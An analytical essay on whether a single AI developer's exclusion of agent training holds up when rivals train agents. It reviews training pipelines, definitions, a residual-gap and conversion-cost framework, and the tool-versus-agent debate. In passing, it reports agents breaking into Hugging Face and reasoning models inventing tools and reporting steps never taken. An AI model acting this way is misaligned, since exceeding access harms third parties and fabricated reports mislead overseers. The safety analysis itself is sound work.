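# Whether one AI developer's refusal to train agents can hold when other developers' models are agent-trained

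## What agent training is and what leaving it out would mean

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task over many steps. It chooses an action, sees the result, and continues until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Agent training is any stage of training meant to make a model better at this. Some researchers propose that a developer leave out agent training and build models that reason well but never learn to act on their own over long tasks. A single developer can decide to do this alone, but whether it achieves much while other developers keep training agents depends a good deal on what the developer leaves out.

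The case for leaving out agent training starts with oversight. When a model only answers questions, its output affects the world only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can take many actions before anyone checks them. One response is Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found much stronger evidence that agents can reach more tools and systems than evidence that they recover from errors or stay within their authority.

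Few leading models now seem to go without agent training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among the coding models that get a whole training stage of agentic and long-context data. For closed models, outsiders mostly have to infer agent training from what the developers advertise. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims the state of the art in computer use, browsing and software engineering, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved most over its predecessor in agentic coding, computer use and long-horizon knowledge work. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for that model lists software code, synthetic text and data used during reinforcement learning. These headings could cover agent training, though they don't mention it.

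### The record of one run

Agent training starts from trajectories, which are records of single agent runs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software maintenance, in which a coding agent has to make a repository work with a new release of a library it depends on, without changing what the program does.

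1. The agent runs the test suite and traces the failure to a library function that the new release removed.
2. It replaces the removed function with its apparent successor throughout the repository.
3. A targeted test passes, but the full suite shows that the broad change broke something else.
4. The agent reverts the change and so restores the repository to its earlier state.
5. It adds a small wrapper that supports the new function and preserves the old behaviour.
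6. It runs the targeted test and the full suite again, and both pass.

The agent starts with a task $q$ and a first observation $o_0$, which together make up its history $h_0$. At each step $t$, it picks an action $a_t$ based on its history $h_t$, and the environment returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$. The history then becomes $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. A trajectory usually also contains the reasoning that the model wrote before each action.

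Ordinary text about programming tends to lack steps 3 and 4. A published code change would normally show only the wrapper. The trajectory also shows the mistake, the evidence that it was a mistake, and the reversal. A model that trains on enough such records learns to correct its own mistakes in the same way.

To act as an agent, a model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools and keeps the loop going. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) breaks one turn of the loop into five operations: collect an observation, retrieve relevant memory, get a proposed action from the model, check the proposal, and execute it. The choice of harness can affect how well a model performs. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. With the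 same weights, the model resolved 21.85% of the issues in one harness and 32.95% in the other.

### Where agent training enters

Developers build current models in stages, and agentic data (trajectories and other text that agents produce while working) can enter at every stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually complete account of this process for six models.

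Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other text. Some of this is synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, and the team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it. Synthetic data need not be agentic, and Singhal and colleagues say that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions. But this is changing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Alice AI Team at Yandex, describes a model that went through a dedicated stage of reasoning and agentic interaction before its release as a "base" model. Developers use that name for a model fresh from pretraining, but it no longer guarantees that the model has had no agent training.

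Mid-training is a later training stage that uses data selected for particular skills, and most of the documented recipes first include trajectories there. One reason is that pretraining often uses passages of about 8,000 tokens, which are too short to hold a long agent run. K2-Horizon's mid-training lengthens the passages from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and includes trajectories from the start. The NVIDIA recipe of Singhal and colleagues consists mostly of records of human software work, such as pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion), commit histories and build logs. Trajectories make up a tenth of the mixture.

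A developer that trains on trajectories also has to decide which parts the model should learn to produce. Singhal and colleagues compute the training signal only on the agent's own turns, because including the tools' responses made the results worse. *SWE-Universe* (2026) computes it on the whole trajectory, so that the model will also learn to predict what the environment sends back.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, the agentic demonstrations cover research, software engineering and terminal work. The team matched the demonstrations' instructions, tool definitions and structured calls to the setting in which the model would later run. Often another model supplies the demonstrations. The K2 Team generated most of its trajectories for this stage with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash,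 two models from other developers. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. It does not require access to the teacher's internals, so an open student can learn from a closed teacher, as Luo and colleagues point out.

When a developer publishes a model's parameters (open weights), anyone can run the model and train it further. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, into an agent using public data.

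The last method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way for its largest model, in settings that included a sandboxed computer, a search engine and a simulated user, and then merged their weights into one model. Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own mistakes. Xu explains that a model trained only by imitation can drift into situations that no demonstration covers, and small errors then compound.

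Not all reinforcement learning is agent training. OpenAI says its reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. A developer can do that kind of training with mathematics problems and no tools, and would keep it if it excluded agent training.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a live command-line session, the largest K2-Horizon model passed 37.8% at the end of mid-training and 70.2% at release. It had reached more than half of its final score before any reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

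### Three versions of the exclusion

The exclusion is a developer's decision to leave out every training stage meant to make its models better at acting over many steps, whether by imitating trajectories or by reinforcement learning in environments with tools, while still training them to reason. Agentic skill or tendencies that reach a model without the developer's intention are leakage. Because the exclusion covers only training meant to have that effect, leakage does not show that the developer broke its word, though it may show that keeping it achieved little.

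A developer could commit to something narrower or broader than this. The narrowest commitment is to do no reinforcement learning in tool environments. The developer's own training logs would show whether it complied, but it could comply and still ship a competent agent. K2-Horizon's two mid-sized models learned from trajectories in mid-training and fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning of any kind. They score 62.6% and 58.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of the 53.2% that the K2 Team lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its medium setting. *No Second Run* (2026) also reports agentic results that it calls strong from a 30-billion-parameter model after light fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, although it concedes that its comparison with other developers' finished models is not like for like.

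Excluding data is stricter because it rules out trajectories at every stage of training. This version includes the procedural one, since reinforcement learning in a tool environment trains the model on trajectories it generates itself. There is some evidence that excluding trajectories lowers performance. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained two copies of a model on 100 billion tokens each, one with trajectories and one without, then applied identical fine-tuning. The copy with trajectories resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified and the copy without them 60.5%, against 59.7% for the same model with no mid-training. Most of the gain therefore came from the trajectories. But all three models went through agentic fine-tuning, so the experiment measures what early trajectories add to an agent-trained model, not how a model trained without any trajectories would perform.

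The data version also has an unclear boundary. It allows pull requests and build logs, which record people working through a problem over many steps, because no agent wrote them. But one of the K2 Team's pipelines replays a repository's pull requests as consecutive requests to a teacher model, producing a single trajectory of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The data version forbids that trajectory, even though it allows the pull requests used to make it.

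The third version excludes an outcome: the finished model performs poorly as an agent. Here the difficulty is saying what "performs" refers to. Luo and colleagues define agentic competence as expected success over a range of tasks,

$$\mathrm{Comp}(\mathcal{A}; \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{E}, B) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[u(q, \tau)\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory that the agent $\mathcal{A}$ produces on task $q$ in environment $\mathcal{E}$ with budget $B$, and $u$ scores it. The agent $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole system of model, stored resources and harness. A developer that releases a model controls only the first of these. To promise the outcome, it would have to promise that competence stays below some threshold for every harness a customer might reasonably build, and it would have to name the tasks, the budget and the threshold. A more modest promise is comparative. One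 can give the excluded model and a similar agent-trained model the same brief adaptation and measure how much worse the excluded one still performs; call this the residual gap.

The outcome version is also the only one a developer can break without doing anything forbidden in training. If better reasoning alone makes a model a better agent, each new model that reasons better takes the developer further from keeping the promise.

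### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone asks and helps, while its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Experiments by Qin and colleagues show how much the two can differ. They wanted to run base models as agents without further training, but found that these models often produce malformed or unstable runs in an ordinary harness. So the harness gave each model the opening steps of another model's run to continue. If the model tried to submit before editing a file, the harness blocked it once and gave a hint. It also gave a hint if the model repeated itself. With this help, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B resolved 34.23% of SWE-bench Verified in one of the harnesses. The model therefore had considerable capability, even though it might not have started the job properly without help.

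Agent training affects both what a model can do and what it tends to do, and developers sometimes intend the second effect. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the aim of its agentic mid-training as producing a base model with "a strong inductive bias for agentic behavior". The K2 Team trained on trajectories mostly without checking whether the answers were correct, because it believed that even trajectories with wrong answers teach useful habits such as exploring a repository, planning and recovering from errors.

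The motive for excluding agent training is largely concern about propensity (what a system does when nobody told it to), while the benchmarks measure capability. A model might learn to use tools from stray data but show no inclination to use them. It might also develop a habit of pressing on with tasks without the competence to do them well, which is arguably worse. An argument that a model will acquire either the capability or the propensity despite the exclusion therefore doesn't establish that it will acquire the other. A habit of exploring repositories is also very different from pursuing a goal against instructions, and a score on SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench provides very little evidence about the latter.

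### Hard cases

Four cases put pressure on the definitions. The table gives a verdict for each version of the exclusion.

| Case | No procedure | No data | No outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns single calls to a calculator | Broken if reinforcement learning taught the calls | Kept | Probably kept |
| The model learns from mathematics solutions by an agent-trained teacher | Kept | Kept as worded | Needs a test |
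| The pretraining text contains agent logs | Kept | Broken on a strict reading | Needs a test |
| Customers run a pure reasoner in a loop | Kept | Kept | May be broken |

Calculator use has a precedent in Toolformer, an early system that, as Zhu and Cai describe it, learned when and how to call outside programs. A model that makes one call, reads the result and answers has not pursued anything over many steps. A sensible place to draw the line is at training examples in which a second action depends on the result of the first. The procedural version, read literally, forbids even a calculator during reinforcement learning. That is surely stricter than its supporters need, and "environments in which the model takes several actions in turn" would be a better wording. Still, every agent has to name a tool, fill in its arguments and read what comes back, and a model that can already do this needs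 less from a harness.

The mathematics solutions contain no actions or observations, so they are not agentic data, whoever wrote them. They look harmless if the worry is skill with tools. If it is propensity, the risk depends on whether a teacher's habits can pass to a student through text on an unrelated subject, which is a question for experiment. A developer unwilling to take that risk would need to exclude all text from agent-trained models, whatever its topic. Because most leading models are agent-trained, that rule would sharply reduce the supply of synthetic data.

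Nobody can keep the strict data version of the commitment, because a single agent log that slips in with web text breaks it. A workable wording would forbid only the trajectories that the developer knowingly includes, or set a tolerated share. The model may still learn more from the logs that slip through than their number suggests. Pretraining, as Singhal and colleagues note, typically masks nothing, so the model learns the actions along with the rest of the text.

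By the definition of an agent, a customer who puts a pure reasoner into a harness that runs it in a loop has built one, without any agent training. Qin and colleagues tested their own 30-billion-parameter model at successive points in its pretraining. It resolved 10.15% of SWE-bench Verified before it had seen any trajectory data, and 27.30% after the next stage, which introduced such data. That stage also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the trajectories, and in both tests the harness supplied the opening steps. The earlier model had also been through no reinforcement learning, so it was not the kind of reasoner the exclusion is meant to allow, and a strong reasoner might do much better. A developer that wants to stop customers from building agents therefore needs something besides a training policy, such as terms of use or an interface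 that blocks the model from connecting to tools.

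## The argument that one developer's exclusion is only symbolic

One reason for calling the exclusion symbolic is that customers can turn a pure reasoner into an agent. Another is that the world will have agents whatever a single developer does. Both points come from an older dispute, which the forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* traces to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an early AI safety institute for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would work out the route and then carry it out.

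Karnofsky meant to reassure by pointing out that if calculating and executing are separate steps, a programmer can leave out the execution step. But that separation also lets anyone else add it back.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied mainly on other grounds. One is that tools are at an economic disadvantage, because a person who has to approve every action becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double its speed. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to examine and how long to think will learn more efficiently. An agent can always refrain from acting where acting doesn't help, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. Finally, people's preferences differ, and "some will inevitably choose to use agents".

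Ediz Ucar made the point more bluntly in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, writing of agents, "Someone will make them, even if you do not." Ucar was replying to a commenter who had suggested that agents would probably not arrive for a long time without reinforcement learning or similar training. Ucar answered that a simple loop would turn even a perfect question-answering system into an agent.

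Supporters of non-agentic AI now concede much of this argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues grant that competition between companies and countries selects for more agentic systems, and they think only global coordination can solve the problem. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, wrote that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one".

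AI companies and their staff make a similar argument about slowing development in general. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies ask for an international framework because, they say, "intense competitive pressure" stops any one company from slowing down alone. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". These statements are about the pace of development, not agent training, but a developer that gave up agent training would face the same competitors.

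### Five premises

Taken together, these remarks suggest an argument with five premises.

1. Other developers train agents and will continue to do so.
2. Their agents' outputs, weights and records of work become widely available.
3. A developer that uses modern data or modern teacher models cannot keep this material out.
4. What gets in is enough to make the developer's model an effective agent.
5. Even if the model stays free of such material, outsiders can convert it into an agent cheaply, or use another model.

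Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, and the case of the Chinese developer DeepSeek illustrates why. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company says it trained its V3 base model on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It also says that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. So a developer can train on another company's outputs without meaning to. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* says only that these outputs might have made the base model better at guessing answers. They were also answers to questions, not trajectories, and a model could train on millions of them without learning to recover from a failed test.

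Even proponents of non-agentic AI give Premise 5 some support. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking their non-agentic system for action plans could bring back some of the risks of agents. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio describes a way to build a safe agent by asking the predictor how likely each of several actions is to achieve the user's goal safely, then using a policy to choose between them. A less careful person could leave out the safety condition. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also raises the possibility that, if someone asks such a system how to cure cancer, the steps in its answer will include building an agent to do it.

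### Two conclusions

Premises 1 to 4 support the conclusion that *the model is not really excluded*, because it has become an agent by another route. Premises 1, 2 and 5 support the conclusion that *the exclusion changes nothing in the world*. People who call the exclusion symbolic often seem to mean both, but either can be true without the other.

Suppose a developer filters its data well and its model remains a poor agent. The exclusion has worked for that model, but if customers who want an agent buy one elsewhere, the developer may have affected only its own sales.

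Suppose the leading developer gives up agent training, but its next model picks up enough from other companies' agents to work well as one. The developer has still stopped producing the best trajectories in the industry. Without those to learn from, other developers' agents may be weaker or arrive later. In that case the exclusion has affected other developers' agents, even though it failed to keep the developer's own model from becoming one.

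Even some pessimists should reject the claim that one developer's exclusion changes nothing. The 2024 forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* agrees that "people are going to make AI agents anyway", but expects systems that plan well without being agents to make matters worse, because later agents will be able to consult them. The post even considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planners. If that is right, a developer that keeps improving its reasoner while excluding agent training makes the situation worse.

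Nor do companies treat competition as a reason to give up every unilateral measure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's revised policy turned some former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. The company kept others regardless of what its competitors do, including a minimum level of protection once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A determined user could in principle look for a less protected model, so the reasoning in premise 5 applies to those protections as well. Anyone who thinks they are worth having already accepts that the existence of substitutes doesn't make a safeguard pointless. How much it weakens the safeguard depends on how good the substitutes are and how hard they are to get. (Whether a developer may do something merely because others will do it anyway is a moral question, and none of the five premises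 answers it.)

### Residual gap and conversion cost

The argument depends on the words "effective" in premise 4 and "cheaply" in premise 5. Both are matters of degree, so it helps to replace the yes-or-no question of whether the exclusion is symbolic with two measurable quantities.

The first is the residual gap. Let $X$ be the excluded model, $T$ a comparable agent-trained model and $b$ a brief adaptation that both receive. The gap is

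$$G(b) = \mathrm{Comp}(T+b) - \mathrm{Comp}(X+b),$$

where $\mathrm{Comp}$ is Luo and colleagues' measure of competence, taken with the same harness, environment and budget for both models. Ideally, $T$ is a twin of $X$ that differs only in having had agent training. An outsider will rarely have such a twin and would have to settle for a model of similar size and similar reasoning scores.

Both models need the adaptation because an excluded model may fail a raw comparison for two different reasons. It may be unable to plan or recover from errors, or nobody may have shown it how to format a tool call. A few examples would fix the second problem. Wang and Heckel (2026) found a large effect of this kind in mathematics. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, they compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions of it that other teams had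 fine-tuned for reasoning. In the reported scores, the fine-tuned versions led by about 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same two-stage adaptation. Each model first practised on a single labelled example, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, where it earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The average gap virtually disappeared, although a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead.

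If agent training works like this, much of the apparent gap between an agent and a pure reasoner may come from unfamiliarity. If the gap remains after the adaptation, as it did for the distilled model, the excluded model has missed something more substantial. Adapting only the excluded model would bias the result in its favour, since the agent-trained model might also improve with practice in that harness.

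However, their method won't transfer directly. Voting works when many attempts end in a short answer that a program can compare, and a long repair to a repository doesn't produce one. An evaluator would more likely use a small set of demonstrations, and the result would depend on which ones. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16% with the dataset. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with several sets of demonstrations and report the range.

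The adaptation set also mustn't overlap with the test. To check for overlap, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared wording, near duplicates and similar meaning.

The adaptation has to stay brief for another reason. With enough demonstrations it becomes agent training, and the gap closes because the evaluator has undone the exclusion. How much training that takes is what the second quantity measures. The conversion cost is the least an outsider must spend to bring the excluded model level with the agent-trained one:

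$$C = \min \{\mathrm{cost}(d) : \mathrm{Comp}(X+d) \geq \mathrm{Comp}(T+b)\}.$$

Here $d$ is whatever the outsider does to the model, including any work on the harness. The cost should cover data, computing, staff time and failed attempts. To measure it, one would give capable teams the same access that real outsiders have and record the least that any successful team spent. That access includes the parameters if the model is open-weight, but it may be only an interface for sending questions if the model is closed, which would make some conversions impossible. The result is always an upper limit, because another team might have found a cheaper way.

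### An example with invented numbers

Take two excluded models with open weights, Alder and Birch. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the agent-trained comparison model | 70% | 70% |
| Success rate of the excluded model after the same brief adaptation | 30% | 55% |
| Residual gap | 40 points | 15 points |
| Conversion cost | $5,000 | $4 million |

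By the gap alone, Alder's developer has done much better than Birch's at keeping agentic skill out. But anyone with $5,000 can turn Alder into an agent as good as the comparison model, and if they publish the result, others can use it for free. Birch was already a fairly capable agent, but very few outsiders could make it a better one.

Whether Alder or Birch is the safer release depends on which users are the concern. Ordinary customers who run the model in a standard harness will get much less autonomous work out of Alder than out of Birch. A small group with some money and a few engineers will get more out of Alder. But if 55% is already enough for that group's purposes, the high cost of converting Birch offers no protection.

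If a third developer offers an agent that completes 68% of the tasks and costs $20,000 a year to use, nobody who merely wants an agent will spend $4 million on converting Birch. The outsider pays the lower of the conversion cost and the price of a substitute, so raising the conversion cost above the substitute's price achieves little. The exception is a buyer who wants an agent with Birch's particular knowledge or reasoning ability, which the substitute may lack.

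### What would refute each premise

Premise 1 would be false if the leading developers gave up agent training for good, either under an agreement that outsiders could check or because agents were no longer profitable. Evidence against Gwern's economic case would also count against it, for example if firms that have people approve a reasoner's suggestions did as well as firms that use agents. A temporary pause would not be enough, because premise 1 is about what developers do over years. For example, Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause its model training because its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

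Premise 2 would be less plausible if the useful material stayed private, with companies keeping their trajectories to themselves and open-weight agents falling well behind closed ones. The length of the delay matters. If public material always lagged the best agents by three years, an excluded model could stay three years behind, and its exclusion would be more than symbolic.

Premise 3 uses the word "cannot", so a demonstration could refute it. A developer would have to train a competitive reasoner, at an affordable cost, on data in which an independent audit found almost no agent records. If it used a teacher model, it would also have to show that the teacher had passed on no agentic skills or tendencies. The developer's intention to exclude such material would be weak evidence, given DeepSeek's experience with ordinary web pages.

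A large residual gap would be telling for premise 4 if it appeared in a model whose developer used ordinary modern data and added no trajectories on purpose. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because another model trained only on text from before agents became common might be an equally good agent. In that case, reasoning ability would have to explain the result, rather than leaked material. Premise 4 would be false as an explanation, but the first model would still not really be excluded. An experiment on leakage therefore needs a model trained only on the older text as a control.

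Under premise 5, outsiders can either convert the excluded model or use another agent, so refuting the premise takes evidence against both options. A high conversion cost shows only that they won't convert the model. One would also have to show that no other available agent can do what they want. That is most likely to be true when the excluded model reasons much better than anything else on the market, so premise 5 is weakest for the developer with the best reasoning model.

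## Whether training in reasoning alone produces an agent

If strong reasoning were enough to make a model a competent agent, a developer could refuse to train agents, keep its data perfectly clean and still produce one. This is plausible, because much of what a coding agent does, such as working out why a test failed, looks like ordinary reasoning. But an agent also has to decide when to look something up, wait for the result and change course when the result contradicts the plan. A model that has only answered questions may have had no practice at these.

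A good test would measure the residual gap between a pure reasoner and its agent-trained twin, and Yandex came fairly close to running one.

### Yandex's comparisons

The last stage of pretraining for Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model develops long reasoning in mathematics and programming. In early experiments, the team ran this stage without tool-use data, then applied the same agentic fine-tuning to the resulting model and a Qwen base model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that Yandex's model did substantially worse than Qwen's on most agentic benchmarks. The team then added agentic data to pretraining, in the form of tool-use records from synthetic software environments and multistep texts converted into trajectories. The gap narrowed substantially, and the new model matched or beat Qwen's on some tasks. The paper gives no figures for these results.

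The comparison with Qwen is weak evidence about the effect of training in reasoning. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, architecture and training text. Qwen's base model may also have been trained on agentic data. If it was, the result fits the view that such data matter. Otherwise, some unknown factor explains Qwen's lead and could also account for part of Yandex's early failure.

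The same section of the report contains a cleaner comparison. The team pretrained two base models, one with agentic data and one without, then gave both the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The model pretrained with agentic data trained more stably and reached a higher level. The team again gives no figures and doesn't say whether the two base models had seen the same amount of text. Still, both models were Yandex's own, and the difference remained after reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. If the weaker model's only problem had been an unfamiliar format, that much practice should have fixed it.

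The report gives figures for the model before and after the reasoning stage, but the final version of that stage included agentic data as well as reasoning traces. After identical fine-tuning, the later checkpoint resolved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified and the earlier one 31.0%, but the 23-point gain can't be divided between the two kinds of data. In a separate experiment, the team added software-engineering trajectories together with examples from non-interactive coding, and the model's software-engineering score rose by only 3 points. If the effect was similar in the final model, most of the gain came from something else, and the reasoning traces are an obvious candidate. However, the effect may have been different in the final model, and the stage also included other agentic data. So the team is probably right that reasoning alone is insufficient for agents, but reasoning may still have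 produced much of the gain.

### Reasoners that leave their tools alone

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a code interpreter to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model specialised in long reasoning, then trained the model by reinforcement learning. It began with strong scores on contest mathematics but hardly ever called the interpreter. Its calls fell towards zero during training, even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, against 1 for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning can do little to strengthen tool use when a model almost never calls a tool.

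Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on demonstrations of tool use before starting reinforcement learning. This time the model used the interpreter and improved, but by the end it had only caught up with instruction-tuned models, which were not specialised in long reasoning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning model having to unlearn its habit of working everything out internally while it learned to use tools. They may be right, but a ceiling set by model size would produce the same result.

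Yu and colleagues found that reasoners tend not to use a code interpreter on one kind of task, contest problems, but this doesn't show that reasoners can't act. A strong reasoner can solve many contest problems without even a calculator, so not using the tool may have been sensible. Yu and colleagues also say that such models do use search engines when a question needs knowledge they lack.

*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder version. Where tools were optional, the model used them in roughly 20–35% of its attempts throughout reinforcement learning. Every attempt that used a tool failed on about 40% of questions, while every attempt without one failed on 25%. Part of that difference may arise because fewer attempts at each question usually used a tool, and the attempts in a smaller group are more likely to all fail.

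Training in reasoning can also push a model's behaviour around tools in what looks like the opposite direction. For *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that a model could answer only with a particular tool, then withheld the tool. One asks for the current time in a named village, and the model should admit that no clock is available rather than invent a clock function and its output. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools in the data, it invented or misused tools more and more often. In another experiment, they compared training on tool-use tasks with and without a written reasoning step. When no tool was available, the original model invented one in 34.8% of cases, compared with 41.4% after training without the reasoning step and 90.2% after training with it.

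These findings are more consistent than they seem, because a model that ignores a real interpreter and one that makes up the output of an imaginary clock both generate for themselves what an agent would get from the environment. This isn't the kind of agency that worries supporters of the exclusion, but a customer who puts such a reasoner into a harness could get an agent that reports steps it never took.

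### Results that point the other way

There is good evidence that reasoning helps a model while it works as an agent. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) ran Qwen3 models of five sizes on a file-handling task, with and without written reasoning before each command. Reasoning raised the success rate at every size except the smallest, 0.6 billion parameters. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) tested 13 current models in a fixed harness, and all of them did better with more reasoning, by up to 17.2 percentage points. But both experiments varied only how much a finished model reasoned during the task, not what it had learned in training. The results would be the same if reasoning helped only models that already knew how to act.

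Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did vary the training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and its score on ACPBench, a test of planning, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. This gain does not show the kind of transfer that would undermine the exclusion, because ACPBench asks questions about plans and the model never has to carry one out. The gain also may not have come from better reasoning. A second copy of the model, trained to imitate a teacher's short answers, barely improved at mathematics (from 27.7% to 32.3% on average, against 53.8% with reinforcement learning), yet its ACPBench score rose even further, to 69.3%. The base model's 10.7% therefore probably reflects trouble with answering test questions at all, which almost any fine-tuning would fix.

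*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most serious counter-evidence. The paper's 72-billion-parameter model learned to repair software through a fixed procedure, answering one question at a time: which file contains the bug, what edit would fix it, and what test would expose it. After mid-training on such material, the model learned long reasoning from examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, then practised code edits through reinforcement learning. It did not work as an agent in either of these later stages.

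Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned four versions of the model on agent trajectories: the original Qwen base, and the model after each of the three stages. The final version matched the original base's best result with about 8 million tokens of trajectories, whereas the base had needed about 400 million. When both were trained on all the available trajectories, the original base gained little from running beyond about 50 turns, while the final version was still making progress after 70.

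This is weaker evidence than it first appears that training in reasoning teaches a model most of what an agent needs, because the mid-training data included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with "reasoning and agentic interaction patterns". The team gave this text four times its natural weight, so it supplied about 80 billion of the 150 billion tokens in that stage. A developer following the data version of the exclusion could not have used it. The mid-trained version caught up with the later two once it had about 200 trajectories, which suggests that much of the saving came from the stage that contained the agentic patterns. The reasoning stages helped most clearly when there were almost no trajectories to learn from.

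The experiment also gives some evidence of what reasoning contributes. Yang and colleagues counted how many issues each fine-tuned model had solved after writing its first fix but before testing it, and how many it had solved by the end. Over three runs of the benchmark's 500 issues, the original base solved 484 by the first count and another 94 by the end. The final version solved 605 and then another 113. So of the final version's 140 extra solutions, 121 came from a better first fix and only 19 from what the model did afterwards. The later steps did improve somewhat, as the final version solved about 13% of the issues still open after its first fix, compared with about 9% for the original base. But most of the advantage came from better diagnosis and repair, which a model can practise without being an agent.

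### Can reasoning and agency be separated?

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, looked for the separation inside the model. They divided each trajectory into tool-use tokens, meaning the text inside a tool call, and reasoning tokens, meaning everything else the model writes. By letting only one kind of token update the parameters, they produced specialised versions of the same model. They also built hybrids in which one version wrote the reasoning and another wrote the calls. For each question, they then expressed a version's chance of success $s$ as

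$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 x_3 + \lambda_{12}x_{12} + \lambda_{13}x_{13} + \lambda_{23}x_{23}.$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 if the version has, respectively, the base model's abilities, training in tool use and training in reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Each paired term is 1 if training developed the two abilities together in the same parameters. Six versions give six equations, enough to solve for the six coefficients. The important one is $\lambda_{23}$, which was mostly negative. This means that training reasoning and tool use together usually gave worse results than their separate effects would predict.

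The explanation lies in the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the gradient for reasoning tokens, $g_r$, was nearly at right angles to the gradient for tool-use tokens, $g_a$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on reasoning changes the loss on tool use by approximately

$$\Delta L_a \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_r,$$

which is close to zero when the two are at right angles. To a first approximation, then, a step that improves the reasoning does nothing for the tool calls, and that is what the exclusion needs.

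Li and colleagues count the decision to search, the interpretation of the result and the plan for the next step as reasoning, and only the search query itself as tool use. The problem with this definition is that reasoning then includes most of what makes an agent worth worrying about. Their tasks were also fairly short and involved question answering and database queries.

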